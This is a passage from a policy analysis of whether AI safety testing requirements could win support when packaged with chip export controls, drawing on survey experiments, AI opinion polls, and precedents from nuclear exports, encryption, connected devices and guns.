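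| None | – | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Infrastructure | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Pause on EPA rules | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The pause on EPA rules was the kind of concession that sponsors offer to win over the other side. It halved the gap between liberals and conservatives, from 0.27 to 0.13, but almost all of the change came from liberals liking the package less, while conservatives' support barely changed. A drop of 0.08 is equivalent to about one respondent in four moving down one step on the four-step scale.

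Marshall and colleagues suggest that negativity bias may be the explanation, with people giving more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like. This would be a combination penalty, but the experiment can't confirm it because participants didn't rate the added policies alone. The infrastructure result is still some evidence of a penalty, since adding infrastructure spending didn't increase support even though national polls found it popular across the political spectrum.

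These results conflict most directly with those of Bergquist and colleagues on economic redistribution, which raised support in 2019 but had no detectable effect in 2021. The later experiment was precise enough to rule out a large average effect, but not a gain of up to about 0.04. The programmes also differed, since the 2019 experiment included a job guarantee and affordable housing, while the 2021 experiment included a tax increase on households earning over $400,000.

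The form of the question probably matters too. Someone might prefer a carbon tax with a job guarantee to one without, but still answer "slightly support" to both. A forced choice would record a gain for the guarantee, while a rating scale would record no change. The rating is more useful for judging whether a package would win a safety requirement the additional supporters it needs.

### Labour and environmental standards in trade agreements

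Trade agreements are closer in form to export licences, because in both a government grants access to something valuable and attaches conditions. At least a third of free trade agreements now include obligations on labour, the environment or human rights, according to *Tradeoffs in Trade*, a study of public opinion in Canada and the United Kingdom. Supporters say such standards are morally right, or that they stop foreign producers from undercutting home companies by treating workers badly or polluting. Critics say they waste bargaining power that could get better terms.

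The study used a conjoint experiment that varied the standards alongside the ordinary terms of a trade deal. This is a better test than a poll asking whether people like labour standards, because respondents may have to give up other terms they want in exchange for the standards.

The average effects from such an experiment can show only whether the standards are popular in themselves. They can't show whether standards turn opponents of trade into supporters, or whether people value a standard more because it is part of a trade agreement.

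Any appeal such standards have would carry over to some AI conditions better than others. Labour standards in a deal with a developing economy mostly bind foreign producers, and they may protect workers at home. A rule that foreign buyers of American chips must screen their customers or test their models could appeal to voters in the same way, because the burden falls abroad. Voters who like that rule might dislike one that requires American developers to test their own models, because it puts the burden at home.

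### What carries over to AI

No published experiment appears to randomly vary whether an AI safety requirement comes with export controls, a government contract or an appeal to rivalry with China. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but each of its proposals aims to strengthen either safety or innovation, so respondents never judge a proposal that combines two goals. Any prediction about AI packages therefore relies on evidence from other policy areas.

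The lopsided committee vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act suggests that chip controls appeal to both parties, at least in Congress. If the public feels the same way, chip controls are most similar to infrastructure in the climate experiments. People would then tend to choose a package with chip controls over one without them, but adding the controls would not change how many people support the testing rule.

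Respondents in these experiments did not hear from opponents. Wicki and colleagues warn that campaigns for or against a real proposal could change how people see it. *Facing trade-offs* (Rettig, Gärtner and Schoen, 2023), an experiment with 2,233 respondents in Germany, found that support for climate policies fell when the question mentioned harm to particular groups in society. An AI package built around competition with China would be especially vulnerable, because opponents could use that same competition to argue that testing slows down American companies while Chinese companies catch up. An experiment that mentions China but leaves out this argument would make support for the package look more secure than it is.

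Survey respondents also do not vote on bills. Marshall and colleagues point out that legislators may bundle policies to win over particular colleagues, with little regard for the public. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a large American climate law, included provisions for oil and gas producers to win over moderate Democrats such as Senator Joe Manchin. Such a concession might have lowered support in a survey, as the pause on EPA rules did, but it was still worth making because the bill needed Manchin's vote. Public reactions could matter later, since legislators also fear primary voters who punish compromise.

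Export terms are much less familiar than wages or housing. Most people know roughly what a $15 minimum wage would mean for them, but few have an opinion about location checks on chips. An experimenter would have to explain the checks first, and the explanation might shape the answers as much as the policy does. People who know little about a policy may also judge it by who sponsors it. In the American climate experiment, Republicans preferred packages sponsored by both parties to those sponsored only by Democrats, and this effect could well be larger on a subject most of them had never thought about.

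A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups, which would rate the research-funding package from the first table with testing, with chip controls, with both or with neither. Half of each group could also read an opponent's argument. The test would need many people because the combination bonus is a difference between two differences, so random error in all four groups makes it less certain. With 2,000 respondents who each give one answer for or against, the measured bonus could be off by about 9 points in either direction. Researchers would need roughly 12,500 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true bonus of 5 points, or fewer if each person judged several packages.

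## What voters say about AI safety rules and chip controls

In polls, large majorities of Americans want mandatory testing of AI systems, and large majorities also want controls on chip exports. But pollsters have nearly always asked about the two separately, and many of the questions come from organisations that campaign on AI. The most careful evidence comes from an academic experiment that covered safety but not chips.

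### Safety or innovation in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, reports a December 2025 conjoint experiment with 14,239 respondents in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

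Respondents chose the safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than the innovation proposals. The gap was 17 points in the United States and about 1 point in China, where it was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation, but they had little preference between rules for safety and rules for innovation.

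People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and safety proposals scored only 0.2 points higher than innovation proposals, which also averaged above the midpoint. Many people who picked safety in the forced choice would apparently have accepted the alternative.

The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Lundgren and Tallberg, who had not planned this comparison in advance, call the first group elites, but it was not a sample of politicians. Most legislators have similar education and income, so they may share the weaker preference for safety, but the experiment did not test that.

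The experiment also tested for the combination bonus described in the previous section. Safety gained about as much support under government rules as under company rules, and about as much under national rules as under international ones. One version of the analysis found a bonus of roughly 2 points for combining safety with government authority, much less than the 12 points that safety gained by itself.

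### Support for the three chip bills

The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit pollster that advocates caution in developing AI. It described three bills before Congress in one sentence each, without arguments for or against, and asked whether respondents supported them.

| Bill | What the question said it would do | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among Democrats / Republicans / independents |
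|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Strengthen congressional oversight of exports of advanced AI chips and technologies to "countries of concern" | 66% | 13% | 21% | 63 / 72 / 61% |
| MATCH Act | Make companies in allied nations follow the American rules against selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 14% | 23% | 59 / 77 / 50% |
| Chip Security Act | Make chip exporters add checks and report signs that chips are going to banned countries or users | 60% | 15% | 24% | 57 / 68 / 54% |

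These descriptions mention benefits but not costs. The MATCH Act question, for example, does not mention how allied governments might react to American rules for their companies.

Support also varies widely by age. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026), 76% of voters aged 65 and over supported the Chip Security Act, compared with 43% of those under 35. Women were twice as likely as men to be unsure (32% versus 16%).

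In the AI Policy Institute's press release *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), director Daniel Colson concludes that voters see advanced chips mainly as a national security concern. But the poll's questions had already introduced that concern by mentioning China, "countries of concern" and banned users. The poll is better evidence that voters approve of keeping technology from hostile countries than that they already had a view on chips.

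### Testing and export controls in one survey

A week earlier, the same pollster had asked 1,007 likely voters about a wider range of AI policies. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full questions, many of which gave arguments for both sides.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Democrats in support | Republicans in support | Opponents' argument in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
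| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% | Slower innovation and too much government control |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% | Red tape, slower innovation and government control |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware for adversaries | 64% | 16% | 61% | 72% | Harm to American competitiveness; other countries build their own industries |
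| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% | Government influence over companies and slower development |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 55% | 26% | 55% | 49% | Limits on American AI while China continues without restrictions |

Testing had at least as much support as export controls in both parties. In the 100-vote example, by contrast, testing had less support than chip controls and had to be combined with them to pass. If the survey is roughly right, testing can win a majority of the public on its own, but it lacks the votes in Congress.

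The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls the 11-point gap between the parties on export controls the widest in the study. It is the widest of the 15 measures on which the report compares the parties, but the full results include wider gaps. For example, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems over no regulation, a gap of 17 points. The margin of error on a gap between the parties is also close to 10 points. Still, Republicans probably do like export controls more than Democrats do, because they were also more favourable to all three chip bills, by 9 to 18 points.

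Some of the questions included arguments about foreign rivals. In the question on mandatory testing, supporters argued that it would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology. Formal safety review, whose question mentioned no adversaries, got 6 points less support. Shared international standards, the only proposal whose opponents cited China by name, got the least support. Rivalry with China may help or hurt a safety rule, depending on which side brings it up, but the proposals also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

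### Choosing between safety and the lead over China

Gallup ran a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

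In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and the lead (80 + 79 − 100). The question on rules presented them as a trade-off with speed and did not mention China. It also combined safety with data security, so some of the 80% may have been thinking mainly of their privacy.

The polling firm Change Research did mention China in its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority also supported slowing China's AI development. Together, these results are about as close as these polls come to showing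 that the public wants both parts of the package.

Trump's voters are divided over whether to prioritize AI safety or competition with China. The news article *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that those who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and beating China with fewer safeguards. Among his other voters, 54% chose safe and well-regulated AI even if China develops faster. A package built around competition with China is meant to appeal to MAGA voters, but many of them see that competition as a reason for fewer safeguards.

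### How the wording affects the answer

The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026. It found that 71% favoured legally requiring independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

That question did not mention Trump, but the three before it mentioned him or quoted officials from his administration. One cited his call for safeguards on AI. Some respondents may therefore have been following their party's leader. The sponsor's announcement, Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, presents the results as agreement with Trump, which fits this reading. Support that depends on his position could fall if he changed it.

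In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 62% of Republicans preferred required government review to voluntary review, compared with 71% who chose a legal testing requirement in the May poll. One reason for the difference may be who does the testing. In the Gallup survey, 72% of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release, while 48% said the government should. A testing rule might gain some Republican support if independent laboratories did the work, though it would still be a government requirement.

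Two polls on state AI laws show how easily a pollster can find agreement. *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), a survey for the technology industry group TechNet, found that 69% of voters agreed that a patchwork of state laws would entrench big developers and hurt small ones. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), published about a week earlier by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" while AI advances. If both samples represent the electorate, at least half of voters would agree with both statements, although the first is an argument against state laws and the second is an argument for allowing them.

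When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight differently worded questions, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The highest figure came from a question that asked people to choose between safety requirements and a system with no regulation, in which users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. In 2023 the institute had YouGov, a large polling company, repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. This suggests that the institute's respondents are not unusual, but any slant in the questions would have skewed both polls.

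### Two polls that asked about packages

The Common Sense Media poll also asked about a real bill that combined AI policy with other measures. In May 2025 the House had narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Of the 1,022 voters surveyed, 59% opposed including the ban, 52% said it made them less likely to support the whole bill, and 15% said it made them more likely to support it.

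The poll is weaker evidence than it appears that an unpopular rider can damage the bill that carries it. Voters could answer "less likely" even if they already opposed the budget bill, or if they disliked the ban but would have supported the bill anyway. The poll's sponsor was also leading a coalition of 77 organisations against the ban. This rider would have blocked safety rules, so the poll cannot show whether voters would reward a bill for adding them.

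The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025), Common Sense Media said that senators had listened to opposition from both parties. The opponents included 17 Republican governors, whose views may have mattered more to Republican senators than any poll.

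The AI Policy Institute's June survey made a more direct comparison by asking about local data centres with and without AI rules. When the choice was between data centres with no AI rules and no data centres at all, 21% would allow them and 57% would not. When the data centres came with safety rules and other guardrails, 47% would allow them and 38% would not. Among Republicans, the guardrails raised support from 30% to 54%.

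Here a safety condition made unpopular data centres more acceptable to voters. A condition on an export licence might do the same for chip sales to China. But the guardrails also included worker retraining and other job protections, so the added support cannot all be attributed to AI safety. The result also shows only that safety rules increase support for data centres. Voters may like the rules just as much when they aren't tied to data centres.

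### From support for the parts to support for the package

In the June survey, 71% supported mandatory testing and 64% supported export controls. The share supporting both could be from 35% to 64%. It would be 35% if everyone who did not support testing supported export controls (71 + 64 − 100), and 64% if every supporter of export controls also supported testing. The same people answered both questions, so the institute could calculate the exact share.

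The share of people who support both parts would still not equal support for a combined bill, because some people who like only one part would accept the other to get it, while some who like both might distrust a large bill. The opposition figures are more useful. Only 13% opposed testing and 16% opposed export controls, so at most 29% opposed one or both. A combined bill would start with few declared opponents, but 16% to 19% were unsure about each part, and a campaign against the bill could win many of them over.

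Combining safety rules with chip controls could also win more support than either would alone. Someone who fears that testing will let China catch up may worry less if the same bill limits China's access to chips. MAGA voters who put beating China ahead of safeguards would be the natural group to poll on this.

### Why approval may not change votes in Congress

Legislators need to know how many people would vote differently because of a policy, which approval figures do not measure. A popular position can lose more votes than it gains. Suppose that out of every 100 voters, 71 support testing and 13 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs testing gains 1.4 votes and loses 2.6. These percentages are invented for illustration.

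These polls don't measure how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues, because none of the questions asked them to rank it against issues such as prices, healthcare and immigration. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, which is a prediction rather than a statement of their own priorities. A Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters found that they consider AI regulation urgent, but people can call any number of issues urgent.

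According to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 81% of voters in toss-up House districts prefer guardrails to no regulation, almost the same as the 78% in the national survey. A candidate in a close race therefore risks little by endorsing guardrails in general. But if the opponent endorses them too, voters cannot use the issue to choose between the candidates, and the winner has no special reason to act on it.

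Legislators can also satisfy this kind of opinion without passing a strong law. The question on mandatory testing specified that companies would run the tests, but not who would check the results or what would happen to a system that failed. A member of Congress could vote for a weak testing rule and truthfully say that 71% of voters support safety tests. Developers would lobby over the details, and most voters would never learn that a stronger version had existed.

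Opinion may have changed since these surveys, the latest of which are from June 2026. In the seven-country experiment, people who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. A serious accident could therefore raise support for testing, and might also make more people willing to base their vote on the issue.

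## Precedents from nuclear exports, encryption, connected devices and guns

Evidence of what legislators and companies do when a real condition costs someone money has to come from other technologies, because polls and survey experiments cannot provide it. The United States attached conditions to exports of nuclear technology in 1978 and of encryption products in 1996, and to government purchases of guns in 2000 and of internet-connected devices in 2020. Congress wrote the nuclear and device conditions into law with almost no votes against. The Clinton administration dropped its encryption condition within about three years, and only one manufacturer agreed to its gun conditions.

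### Nuclear exports: inspections in return for reliable supply

GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) explains how a civilian nuclear programme can bring a country close to a bomb. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 or 4%, while weapons need about 90%. But several countries had or were planning plants that could make weapons-grade material. Reactors also produce plutonium, and 5 to 10 kilograms of it is enough for a weapon. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device built with Canadian and other technology.

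Congress responded with the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which set diversion conditions on American nuclear exports. A country without nuclear weapons could keep buying American reactors, nuclear material and sensitive technology only if it accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including plants it had built itself or bought elsewhere. Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), including on-site inspections, to detect anyone moving material into weapons. Buyers also had to guard the material, keep it out of explosives, and get American consent before reprocessing it or passing it on.

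In return, Congress promised to make nuclear trade more dependable. The Act committed the United States to supplying fuel reliably to countries with sound non-proliferation policies, and it required the President to negotiate an international authority that would guarantee fuel. The executive branch had 60 days to give its judgement on each export. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, then took more than 120 days, the President could approve the export himself, subject to review by Congress. In his signing statement, President Jimmy Carter said the Act would make licensing more predictable.

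The Act also let the President waive the inspection requirement if refusing an export would seriously harm non-proliferation or national security. Congress then had 60 days to overrule him. The waiver gave members who feared a rigid rule some reason to accept the requirement.

The Act passed by 411 to 0 in the House in September 1977 and by 88 to 3 in the Senate the following February, but senators were more divided over strict reviews. Earlier on the day of the final Senate vote, they voted 56 to 36 to set aside an amendment that would have let the Commission waive full reviews, so that it reviewed a licence only once every five years, according to *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 665* in Voteview's roll-call database. At most three of those 36 then voted against the Act. The rest presumably preferred a law with strict reviews to no law, so the 56 to 36 vote is a better measure of support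 for strict reviews.

Congress never voted on the safeguards without the trade promises, so it is hard to say whether the promises won any votes. Nobody in the House was opposed, and the safeguards might well have passed alone. Two years earlier, an attempt to link the two had complicated the non-proliferation bill's progress. Papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describe a negotiator who hoped to persuade Senator Charles Percy, a sponsor, to add a guarantee of a prompt vote on nuclear fuel. A White House aide reported that even that guarantee would not meet the terms his colleagues had set that morning. The bill did not become law that year.

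### What the nuclear bargain delivered

*Nuclear proliferation*, a review of reactions to Carter's policy, reports that critics said the Act would unfairly hurt American trade. The Ford administration had worried about this too. A briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Policy Statement* file warned that suppliers less concerned about proliferation could take over the market.

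American companies lost much of the market, but most of the loss came before the Act. They supplied 86% of the reactor capacity exported in the non-communist world from 1970 to 1973, 45% from 1974 to 1977, and 39% from 1978 to 1980. The last figure covers only 12 reactors, so one more average-sized American sale would have raised it by about 8 points. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found little evidence that the Act had caused lost sales, though earlier American policies had contributed to losses in Brazil and Iran. Industry officials did blame the Act for the loss of one contract for a reactor vessel and parts in Argentina, which they valued at $60 million.

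Foreign governments objected more strongly than Washington had expected. Some said the United States was imposing new conditions on agreements already in force, and others said it was denying them energy independence. Most were reluctant to renegotiate, but Australia and Canada, which had strict export policies of their own, did.

The United States also fell short on its side of the bargain. By 1981 the plan for an international fuel authority had made little progress. The Commission issued most minor licences on time but missed the deadlines for the vast majority of major exports, such as reactors. Congress had promised to help developing countries with other sources of energy, but no money followed. Officials enforced the safety requirement but neglected much of the partner goal.

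The effect on proliferation is harder to judge. In the three years after the Act, twelve more countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Spain moved towards full inspection. India and South Africa still refused it, and Pakistan appeared to be seeking a bomb. GAO could not tell how much American law had influenced these events. Inspections also have limits. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* notes that violations came to light in Iraq and North Korea in the 1990s. The condition nevertheless remains in the U.S. Code.

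### The reactor-safety measure that Congress rejected

In 1978 the same House rejected a much milder measure on reactor safety. The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency, was lending about $1.6 billion a year for reactors abroad. An amendment would have required the bank to send Congress an evaluation of nuclear safety standards in each country where it helped finance a reactor. The amendment lost by 266 votes to 106, according to *Other Nuclear Exports* (1978), part of a scorecard on members of Congress by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

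The courts did not make safety abroad a licensing condition either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let Westinghouse export a reactor to the Philippines without examining its effects on health, safety and the environment there. Opponents sued, pointing out that 32,000 American military personnel were in the area. A federal appeals court upheld the licence, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981).

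Safeguards check whether nuclear material is going into weapons, while reactor safety standards concern whether a reactor will injure people even if everyone uses it as intended. The House supported safeguards unanimously but would not ask for a report on safety standards. This is the nearest historical parallel to the difference between diversion conditions and model-safety conditions.

One vote on a bank's funding is weak evidence, and members may have voted as they did because they disliked the paperwork or worried about a struggling industry. A reactor accident in the Philippines would also have hurt mostly Filipinos, whereas an AI system trained abroad could cause harm in the United States. American legislators may therefore care more about the safety of exported AI than they did about the safety of exported reactors.

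### Encryption: export permission in return for access to keys

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, partly because it could keep police and intelligence agencies from reading messages. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible values, so longer keys are harder to guess. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values.

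The Clinton administration wanted companies to build key recovery into their encryption products, so that a third party could supply the key when officials had legal authority to demand it. On 1 October 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products after a single review if they committed to building and marketing products with key recovery. The offer would last up to two years. After that, the newsletter IEEE Cipher (1996) reported, companies could no longer export 56-bit products without key recovery.

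The accompanying goals were commercial. In its statement, reproduced by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the White House promised to support electronic commerce and keep American manufacturers competitive. The policy also had a domestic purpose. Americans could use any encryption they liked in the United States, but most companies did not want to make separate versions for domestic sale and export, so a condition on exports could put key recovery into American products without a law requiring it.

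Congress did not vote on the condition. President Clinton moved control of these exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in an executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). Commerce put the terms into force on 30 December with a rule in the Federal Register (1996). The administration planned to ask Congress for a law that would protect companies that held encryption keys against some lawsuits.

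Software companies complained that the export rules reduced their sales and helped foreign competitors. Many businesses saw a use for key recovery, since an employee might lose a key, but they wanted customers to decide whether to buy it. Privacy groups objected to government access itself. The Commerce Department relaxed the rules by letting companies hold their own keys or store them overseas. This weakened the condition, but the opposition continued.

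The administration then retreated in stages. On 31 December 1998 Commerce stopped requiring a key-recovery plan for 56-bit exports. In September 1999 it announced that, with some exceptions, companies could export encryption with keys of any length and without key recovery. The new rules followed in January 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that the rules seemed to satisfy the industry, but privacy groups still worried about surveillance.

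Meanwhile, members of Congress had introduced bills to spread strong encryption. Five committees amended one of them, H.R. 850, into versions that partly contradicted each other, so it was far from certain that Congress would free exports by itself. But the bills weakened the administration's bargaining position because they gave companies a reason to hold out for export permission without the condition.

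The condition also made the product worse for foreign customers. A German bank, for example, would have had to trust that nobody would misuse the spare access to its messages. Nuclear buyers disliked inspections too, but inspections did not reduce the electricity a reactor produced.

### Connected devices: security standards for what the government buys

Cameras, sensors and other devices connected to the internet can give attackers a way into a network. In 2017 Democratic Senator Mark Warner and Republican Senator Cory Gardner introduced a bill to set minimum security requirements for devices the federal government buys. Neither that bill nor a similar one from 2018 reached a vote, according to MSSP Alert's *Senate Passes IoT Security Legislation to Protect Feds Device Procurement*. The senators tried again in 2019, with Democratic Representative Robin Kelly and Republican Representative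 Will Hurd leading the effort in the House.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on 14 September 2020, according to the Social Security Administration's *House Passes H.R. 1668, the Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity Improvement Act* (2020). The Senate approved it on 17 November by unanimous consent, which any senator could have blocked by objecting. The *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* became law on 4 December. Neither chamber recorded individual votes. The lack of objections shows that nobody cared enough to stop the bill, but it doesn't show that most members wanted it.

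The Act left the details to the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had to publish standards and guidelines for agencies, including minimum requirements for managing cybersecurity risks from these devices. The House had first negotiated with the Senate to settle differences between their versions, according to the law firm Hunton's *IoT Bill Heads to White House* (2020).

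The bill's sponsors also wanted to improve security in the wider market. They argued that federal purchasing power would push manufacturers towards safer devices for everyone, according to the Benton Institute's *Senate Approves Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act* (2020). The same requirement served legislators who cared only about the government's own networks and those who cared about consumers, so the sponsors did not need to trade votes between the two groups.

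It is less clear why the bill took three years. Digital Guardian's *Congress Passes IoT Bill, Last Hurdle to Becoming Law* (2020) calls it bipartisan and uncontroversial, so strong opposition seems unlikely to explain the delay. Congress has limited time, and even an unopposed bill can wait for years if those who control the schedule don't prioritize it. California may have helped the bill pass by enacting a law in 2018 that required "reasonable" security features in smart devices. Manufacturers that had to add security for California had less to lose from a federal standard.

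The Act's passage does not show that devices became safer. The law firm Wiley predicted in *Senate Unanimously Passes IoT Security Act* (2020) that the Act's effects would spread through the private sector, but manufacturers could still sell insecure devices to anyone outside the federal government.

### Guns: a purchasing preference and a boycott

On 17 March 2000 Smith & Wesson, the largest American handgun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several state and local governments. According to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD 2000), the company promised to put locks and other child-safety devices on all its guns. It also promised that newly designed handguns would have "smart gun" technology, which is supposed to let only the owner fire the gun. The agreement also called for tougher screening of buyers. It therefore covered both how the product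 works and who can get it, as a bill with model-safety and diversion conditions would.

In return, governments agreed to drop lawsuits against Smith & Wesson or not to bring new ones. They dropped about 15 of 29, according to Robert Hausman in Small Arms Review. The day after the signing, HUD Secretary Andrew Cuomo also said he would direct the country's 3,200 public housing authorities to favour companies that adopted the new code (HUD 2000). HUD recruited cities and counties to do the same when buying guns for their police. Twenty-eight had joined when the administration announced the coalition, and 411 by June.

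The preference was weaker than it looks from these numbers. It applied only to comparable weapons that met the police's needs at a comparable price, so in practice it was a tie-breaker. Relief from the lawsuits was probably worth more to Smith & Wesson.

The gun lobby treated the company as a traitor. NRA-ILA (2000), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), called the agreement "an act of craven self-interest". The NRA itself did not call for a boycott, according to *How the NRA nearly put Smith & Wesson out of business*, but other groups organised boycotts. By the end of March, one of the country's largest gun wholesalers had stopped carrying the company's handguns, and shops had begun their own boycotts. *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a report from the advocacy site Smoking Gun, concludes that the boycott almost bankrupted the company. No other manufacturer had signed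 the agreement by late June.

Even some supporters of gun control were unimpressed. The Violence Policy Center, which campaigns against gun violence, examined the company's interpretation of the deal in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) and found that the agreement mostly wrote down what the company already did. Dealers would have to follow the new sales rules only for Smith & Wesson products, although many people had first thought the rules would cover every gun in the shop. The company faced a severe boycott over terms that its potential allies considered weak.

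Opponents in Congress attacked the preference through riders on several spending bills. The Congressional Record's *Smith & Wesson (business)*, an index of debates, lists efforts to bar it in defence spending in May, in HUD's funding in June and in the federal firearms agency's budget in July. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the House voted 218 to 207 in June for an amendment to HUD's spending bill that opposed the programme.

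Congress was closely divided over the preference, and the amendment would have failed if six members had switched sides. The gun trade was more united, and its wholesalers and shops could punish Smith & Wesson without waiting for a vote.

### Testing the explanations

Several factors could explain the difference between these cases. One, included in the table, is that Congress enacted the nuclear and device conditions, while the executive branch created the encryption and gun conditions.

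| Possible explanation | Nuclear exports (enacted) | Encryption (abandoned) | Connected devices (enacted) | Guns (blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side setting the condition dominated the market | No longer by 1978 | Companies cited foreign rivals | No, many other buyers | No, many other buyers |
| The other side had alternatives | Yes, French, German and Canadian reactors | Yes, foreign products | Yes, private customers | Yes, other gun brands |
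| A trusted body could set or check the standard | Yes, the IAEA | No, key recovery needed a new system | Yes, NIST | Partly, for simple locks but not smart guns |
| Opponents were organised | Yes, but they got little of what they wanted | Yes, companies and privacy groups | None prominent | Yes, gun groups and dealers |
| The buyer gained from the condition | Little | Little | Yes | Somewhat |
| Congress enacted the condition | Yes | No | Yes | No |

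Market dominance explains little about whether Congress adopts a condition. American companies' share of reactor exports had already fallen by almost half when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act passed. Dominance may matter more for what the condition achieves. By 1981, buyers who disliked the American terms could buy reactors from France or West Germany, so the buyers' governments had less reason to accept new inspections.

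Foreign substitutes alone cannot explain the outcomes, since reactor makers and software companies both faced them. But they may have determined how hard companies fought. Reactor makers could point to a handful of large contracts they had lost, many for other reasons. Software companies expected to lose sales for as long as the rules lasted, and their products were spreading through the whole economy. The gun case shows that substitutes can also be domestic, since American shops sold other American brands instead.

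The existence of a trusted standard fits the cases better. The IAEA had been operating for two decades when Congress required its safeguards everywhere, and more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons had accepted the principle by 1981. NIST had not yet written the connected-device standards when Congress passed the law requiring them, so members agreed on who would write them without agreeing on every detail. In 1996, by contrast, the administration was asking companies to promise products for a key-management system that had not yet been built. Smart guns were also still being developed. In both cases, companies had to commit before anyone could tell them what compliance would cost.

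Opponents' leverage mattered more than whether they were organised. Organised opposition easily explains the outcome in three of the cases, but the nuclear industry also had trade associations, and they did not stop the Act. Gun dealers could withhold sales from the company that signed, and software companies had allies in Congress writing bills to free exports. The nuclear industry was fighting a cause that carried far more weight with the public. By the 1970s proliferation had become one of the most visible national security problems of the Cold War, according to *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*.

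The benefit to buyers helps explain the device law, because the agencies paying for security would themselves be more secure. Police departments had less to gain from the gun agreement, because much of its purpose was to keep guns away from children and criminals. But buyer benefit doesn't explain nuclear exports, where foreign buyers accepted inspections mainly to reassure the United States and their neighbours.

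In all four cases, the outcome matches whether Congress approved the condition, but approval may be more a sign of support than a cause of it. A condition that few people oppose can get through Congress, while officials who lack the votes because of serious opposition may turn to executive action. Legislation does give a condition some protection. Commerce withdrew the key-recovery requirement by changing its own rules, whereas removing the nuclear safeguards would take another Act.

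### How much four cases can prove

With only four cases, an explanation can fit them all by luck. Suppose none of the six explanations in the table mattered, and each had an independent 50% chance of matching each outcome. Any given explanation would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes, and the chance that at least one of the six would is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or about 32%. The real risk of being misled is probably higher, because entries such as "partly" can be read in favour of a preferred explanation.

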